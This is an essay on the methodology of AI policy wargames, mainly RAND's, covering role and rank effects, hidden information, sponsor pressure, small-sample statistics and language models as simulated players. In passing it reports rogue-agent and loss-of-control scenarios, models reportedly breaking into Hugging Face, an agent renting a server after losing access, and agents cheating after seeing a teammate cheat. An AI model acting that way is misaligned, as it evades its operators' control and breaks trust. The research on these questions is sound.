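Who plays also affects what the teams' behaviour can show. Players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritise making AI safe, but none of the in-person games took place in China, and the players were mostly Europeans and Americans. Their choices are better evidence of what Westerners interested in AI risk expect of the Chinese government than of what it would do.

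When a group mixes professional backgrounds, players may argue about what deserves attention without disagreeing about how AI behaves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with technical backgrounds focused on capabilities, while those from policy or business focused on governance or markets.

For Robot Insurgency, RAND started with government offices whose work involved AI or might be affected by AGI, then added people whom invitees and its own AI policy experts recommended. Smith and colleagues deliberately mixed technical and non-technical policymakers, but the four groups ended up very different:

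| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

This makes an issue more significant if it came up in all four runs, since it can't depend on having a principal or a junior analyst in the room. An issue that came up in only two is harder to interpret. Players in two runs discussed how the public might react, including what people might do to protect themselves from the AI, but Smith and colleagues don't identify the runs. If they were runs 1 and 3, analysts may enjoy the topic and officials avoid it, but if they were runs 2 and 4, the topic may be one that occurs to people who have held high office.

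### Roles and rank

Assigned roles create disputes, as when players cast as ministers defend their departments. Roles can also hide disputes, because a player who privately agrees with the other side may keep quiet if her character would disagree.

Players bring a lot of themselves to their roles, judging by Intelligence Rising. Even American players had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Many players were also more comfortable playing Western leaders or companies than Chinese ones, although the facilitators couldn't tell whether the confident performances were more accurate. This makes the exercise more useful for studying what players believe than for studying China.

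RAND had a different difficulty because two of its four groups included current or former principals in roles they knew from experience. A former deputy secretary who plays a similar official may argue from years of habit, and even she might not be able to tell which arguments come from the role and which reflect her own opinion.

Differences in rank mostly hide disputes. In RAND's second run, three current or former principals sat with four junior analysts. An analyst who thinks a former deputy secretary is wrong about AI has good reasons not to say so, especially if he might later want to work for her. This is a particular problem in AI exercises because the junior person may be the one who uses the latest models every day. Conformity among equals also hides disputes. If the first four speakers blame China, the fifth needs some confidence to blame a rogue agent.

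### What only one player knows

In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment on what psychologists now call a hidden profile, a situation in which group members have different pieces of the relevant information. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and Candidate B has three good points and six bad ones. Each judge knows all of A's bad points and all of B's good points, but only two of A's good points and two of B's bad ones, so B looks better to each of them.

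The judges could find the right answer by sharing all their information. Groups rarely do this, partly because people are more likely to mention and repeat what everyone already knows. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues, who later combined 65 studies of this kind, found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on shared information, but did not necessarily bring out more of what individuals knew. The groups in that comparison had three to eight members, while RAND's exercises have ten to sixteen players.

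The railway exercise could go wrong in this way, as in the following scenario, which adapts an example about a criminal suspect from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*. Everyone knows that the contractor's card paid for the server and that the police can't find him. Three players also each know one fact that points to the agent. The transport minister knows that the agent had access to his email, the cybersecurity chief knows that somebody rented the server four minutes after engineers withdrew the agent's password, and the interior minister knows that the contractor was on a plane at the time. Each of them counts two facts against the contractor and one against the agent, so they all blame the contractor. If they had shared what they knew, they would have counted three against the agent.

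RAND gives all its players the same briefing, so hidden profiles shouldn't arise from the scenario. They can still arise from players' professional knowledge, particularly in exercises about cyberattacks. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, point out that security firms hold detailed data from their own clients, while the US defence department keeps its data in separate, highly classified programmes. There are no agreed figures for what a cyberweapon does. Two players who disagree about how quickly an attack spreads may both be right about the networks they know. If one of them can't reveal why she is so sure, the others may assume she is pessimistic about AI.

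Unshared knowledge can hide a dispute, as on the railway, or create one that would disappear if people could talk freely. Jargon creates disputes too. Kollars and Schechter describe a "vocabulary barrier" among cyber experts from different institutions, and the same problem arises in AI with words such as "control", which engineers and lawyers use to mean different things. It would help if each player restated the other's claim to the other's satisfaction before a notetaker recorded a dispute.

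Kollars and Schechter also warn that a poorly specified scenario can bias players' ideas of what cyberspace is for, such as fighting wars or committing crimes. The same objection applies to the AI exercises. Robot Insurgency's designers chose to focus on loss of control, whereas the criminals in the FlowGPT scenario have a model that does what they ask. The European officials who played the FlowGPT scenario had little reason to argue about rogue AI, so their silence about it isn't evidence that they agreed.

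Another problem is that the subject keeps changing between games. The Naval War College ran a wargame about critical infrastructure in 2017 and again in 2019, and in those two years the financial sector had adapted to cloud computing. Kollars and Schechter point out that few naval games have this problem, because the ocean works the same way each time. An AI scenario can become outdated even faster. People who played Robot Insurgency in the spring of 2025 could not have known that OpenAI's models would break into Hugging Face in July 2026. If players today were quicker to blame a rogue agent, that news might explain it better than any difference between the groups.

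### Pressure from above

Sponsors and superiors can create or hide disputes. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) writes that the director's bosses, the senior players and the sponsor can all damage a game. He watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while leading one of its teams, which seriously damaged the results for its four-star sponsor. In another major game, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative insisted on changing the design halfway through, so analysts couldn't connect what they learned before the change with what they learned after it.

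Some sponsors also have an answer they want to promote. They can prevent a dispute by leaving out the option that would have divided the players, and readers of the after-action report won't know there was anything to disagree about.

Downes-Martin cites research that found three conditions in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody in their field expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. People who run games about AGI can easily meet all three conditions without being dishonest. He advises directors to ask the sponsor in person what they want from the game and why, and to document any change that somebody forces on the game, along with its likely effects.

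Smith and colleagues partly met that standard. They disclosed that they made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion, but did not describe the changes. Sharper options may only be clearer, but they may also be further apart. In that case, later groups would have disagreed more than earlier ones even if their beliefs were the same.

Funding is a subtler influence, because funders' interests probably affect which scenarios get written in the first place. There is more money for exercises about rogue AI than for exercises about AI that proves disappointing. Donors to RAND's centre include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have both given heavily to work on AI safety. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and nothing in the reports suggests otherwise.

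### What goes into the notes, and what there is time for

Notetakers mostly leave disputes out of the record. RAND's notetakers were listening for key issues and for capabilities and plans that the government lacked, so they could easily have omitted an argument that pointed to none of these. But the choice of which games to write up can exaggerate conflict. The Intelligence Rising facilitators wrote up only 17 of their 43 games on the standard form. If they were more likely to write up dramatic games than dull ones, the forms they reread before the study would have made the games look more quarrelsome than they were.

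The three facilitators also describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, so if one of them overlooked an argument, the others may well have missed it too. They would like other teams to build and run their own games for comparison.

If briefings take up 20 minutes of a two-hour session, 13 players have less than eight minutes each to speak across both turns. Some disagreements will never come up, and others will stay unresolved because nobody has time to discover that the two sides are using a word differently.

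### What a handful of runs can show

Even if an exercise had none of these biases, four runs would not be many. Suppose that a dispute would arise in a fraction *p* of all the groups that the organisers might recruit. The chance that it arises in every one of *n* independent runs is *p*ⁿ. With four runs and *p* = 0.47, that is about 5%. Someone who has seen the dispute in four runs out of four can therefore be 95% confident only that it would arise in at least 47% of groups. In general, this lower limit is 0.05 to the power of 1/*n*:

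| Runs, with the dispute in every one | Lowest frequency compatible with this | An exercise with this many reported runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | Robot Insurgency |
| 6 | 61% | Two Moonshots |
| 10 | 74% | Viral Uplift |
| 29 | 90% | None so far |

A mixed result is even less informative. If a dispute arises in two runs out of four, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency goes from about 7% to 93%. More runs help only if they use the same scenario. RAND had completed 52 runs by about October 2025, but they were spread over nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each.

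These figures are also optimistic because they are calculated as if the runs were independent. Runs with the same facilitators, and with players who recommended one another, will resemble each other more than independent runs would.

Analysts usually pick out the key issues after reading the notes from all the runs. Suppose there are 20 possible issues, and each has a 50% chance of coming up in any given run. The chance that a particular issue comes up in all four runs is 1 in 16, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 72%. An analyst who looks for an issue common to every run will therefore probably find one. To avoid this, the organisers could use the first few runs to draw up a list of disputes, then count how often those disputes occur in the later runs only.

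An objection can also come up in every run without most players holding it. If 15% of potential players would raise some objection, a group of twelve has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.85¹²) of including at least one of them, and the objection would come up in all four runs more than half the time. So when Smith and colleagues report that players in all the exercises doubted that the government could shut down the machines, the doubters could have been anything from a fairly small minority to everyone. A show of hands would have shown how many there were.

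### Separating beliefs from artefacts

Private votes are the cheapest test. Players write down their views on a disputed claim before play, and again afterwards when they are out of role. The organisers then compare the votes with what people argued at the table:

| Private votes before | During play | Private votes after | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Split | Split | Players hold different beliefs |
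| Agreed | Split | Agreed | Roles, wording or the rules created the dispute |
| Split | Agreed | Split | Rank, conformity or lack of time hid the dispute |
| Agreed | Split | Split | Something in the exercise changed some players' minds |

The last row needs follow-up, since either a good argument or a frightening scenario could have changed a player's mind. Asking her again a month later would help, because the fright should fade faster than the effect of the argument. Voting before play also alerts players to what the organisers are interested in. To reduce this effect, an organiser could put the disputed claim among a dozen others, or ask only half the groups beforehand.

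Having players swap roles tests more directly whether a dispute comes from the roles themselves. The players acting as transport and interior ministers could switch and discuss the same decision again. If the new transport minister now defends the trains, the argument comes from the role, but if the original one still defends them as interior minister, she probably believes it. People dislike contradicting what they said half an hour ago, so it is better to assign roles at random over many runs and check whether a player's role or private vote better predicts their argument.

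Running the same scenario with different kinds of people tests whether recruitment affects which disputes arise. RAND could hold four runs for people who work on AI risk and four for people who think the risk is overblown. If a dispute arose in four of the eight runs and recruitment made no difference, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that all four were with a particular group, and a 17 in 70 chance (about 24%) that at least three were. Eight runs would therefore detect only a huge difference, though nobody can detect even that now.

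The people who code the notes should not know which result the organisers expect, or which kind of group each set of notes came from. A coder who expects officials to worry about China is more likely to read an ambiguous remark as being about China. RAND's analysts watched the sessions they later analysed, and the Intelligence Rising facilitators analysed their own games, so neither could be blind in this way. Outsiders could easily recode the notes if someone first removed the names and job titles.

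*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) shows that wargames can be run as proper experiments. Its game was set around an American carrier group near Taiwan and played by 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who filled in surveys before and after play. The teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon against Chinese militia boats. The organisers randomly chose whether to tell each team that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew had a lot of training or little. In the next move the weapon misfired and caused casualties, and the organisers randomly chose whether China then escalated or tried to preserve the status quo.

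China's behaviour affected what the human teams chose to do, but the accuracy of the AI and the crew's training had no significant effect. Long arguments about a topic therefore don't show that it matters to the decision. A team might debate the weapon's accuracy for twenty minutes and give the same advice whatever the figure was. However, an even split would leave only 24 teams on each side of the comparison, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. RAND could use the same method by telling half its groups that the rogue agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and the other half that they had escaped from an American one.

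### Do people disagree in the same way outside exercises?

If people who have never taken part in a tabletop exercise disagree in the same way, the exercise probably didn't cause the disagreement. The most useful comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 "adversarial collaboration" between 22 people who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity over the next century.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the "concerned" participants were all experts in the field. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, who were mainly generalist forecasters with very good records, gave a median of 0.12%. The two sides exchanged arguments and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

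Neither side moved far. Answering one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of twenty. The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called the sceptics' long-run worry one of the institute's many thought-provoking conclusions. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) attributed the remaining disagreement to different views of the long-term future and of which side has the burden of proof.

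These participants had no roles to play and no imaginary crisis to resolve under time pressure, yet the gap between them persisted. That is good evidence that roles and time pressure don't explain the large disagreement about how dangerous AI is. We can't infer from it how common the disagreement is, because the institute picked participants who disagreed. It also doesn't help with narrower questions, such as whether a government could shut down its robots.

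Disputes outside AI can also leave beliefs unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said there had been no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The AI project later appeared in a journal as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle that mentions the "limits" of the method.

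The percentages are now dated, since participants gave them only weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that in the institute's forecasting tournament the previous year, both experts and professional forecasters gave forecasts of AI benchmark scores and computing power for 2024 and 2025 that all turned out too low. A sceptic who knew in 2023 what agents can do today might have given a different number. The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts repeatedly. Repeated surveys are a better way to see whether a disagreement narrows as evidence comes in, partly because experts answer them without a minister present.

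*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises behind what "doomers" and "boomers" said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An analyst does much the same with the notes from an exercise. Unlike players, podcast guests have no assigned roles, but they do have an audience and often a company or a book to promote.

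Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise divided between those who most feared falling behind China and those who stressed safety. Policy debates divide in much the same way. Yuan (2026), introducing a RAND paper to Chinese readers for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes one camp that insists on rapid progress in AI and another that regards AI as an existential threat. The paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), argues that both camps need a world in which people keep meaningful control over their future alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build such a world. In Yuan's summary, even the United States and China share an interest in not losing the ability to determine their own futures.

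That paper is not independent confirmation of the exercises. Joel Predd led both *Two Moonshots* and the paper, and two of his co-authors on the paper also worked on RAND's exercises. What they saw in the exercises may well have informed their view of the wider debate. The same caution applies to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which RAND helped to commission. In that collection, experts consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. A commentary from CNAS (2025), a different think tank in Washington, describes a similar division, with some experts convinced that AGI is impossible and others that it is imminent.

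*Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a roundtable held in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025, attended by about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. They disagreed about how soon AGI might arrive and what the term means. One speaker described it as the equivalent of "millions of programmers", limited only by computing power, another as a set of "deception machines" that would leave governments confused, and a third as AI that automates AI research. RAND's players had much the same problems with definition and timing, but the roundtable participants had them without being given a scenario.

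The participants agreed on "no-regrets" steps, such as making contingency plans and giving the government its own ability to test models. RAND's players also looked for no-regret actions. But the organisers had put this question on the agenda, so some of the agreement may come from the exercise itself. A group asked to look for steps everyone can support will usually find some. People also agree more easily to planning in general than to a particular plan with a budget.

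The roundtable shares some of the exercises' other weaknesses. RAND experts attended, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was both a partner and a funder. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore can't tell how many other participants agreed with the speaker who feared deception machines.

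### Can language models stand in for the players?

Running a single scenario twenty-nine times would take several hundred busy people. A language model could play it hundreds of times over a weekend, with the roles shuffled each time. But studying disputes requires players who disagree, and early results showed language models doing this poorly.

Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate the teams in their Taiwan game, with 80 games for each set-up. The models did fairly well if judged only by outcomes. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed with one another. Lamparth and colleagues called this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when they stressed in the instructions that players must reach agreement through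 discussion.

Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. GPT-3.5 came closest to the humans' choices, although its discussions were worse than those of the newer models. Choosing a model by outcomes alone would therefore have meant choosing the one least useful for studying how people reason.

The set-up may be partly responsible. A single model wrote the parts of all six players on a team, in about 1,050 words per move, or about 175 words per player. Giving each player a separate copy of the model, with its own briefing and some private information, would be a fairer test. The models also chose more actions in total when they simulated more discussion, so a discussion length that organisers might choose for convenience can itself distort the results.

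All three models are now old. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to hold less farcical discussions, which is likely, since GPT-4 already improved on GPT-3.5. But newer models may still not disagree when people would. In Vaid's 2026 experiments, agents based on leading models rarely cheated alone but mostly did after seeing a teammate cheat. Agents that follow each other so readily could hide a dispute, as deferential junior analysts would.

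The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, use the *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* to run games in which people play alongside or against simulated characters. They aim to learn how humans and AI can work together. Because some of the players are real people, a dispute in these games could reveal what a player believes.

Simulated characters might also help find artefacts. An organiser could seat a junior analyst with several simulated officials, have one of them voice the analyst's private doubts in half the runs, and keep them all confident in the other half. If she voices her doubts only when a simulated official has raised them first, conformity was hiding a dispute. This would be hard with real deputy secretaries, who would need to follow a script consistently across many runs.
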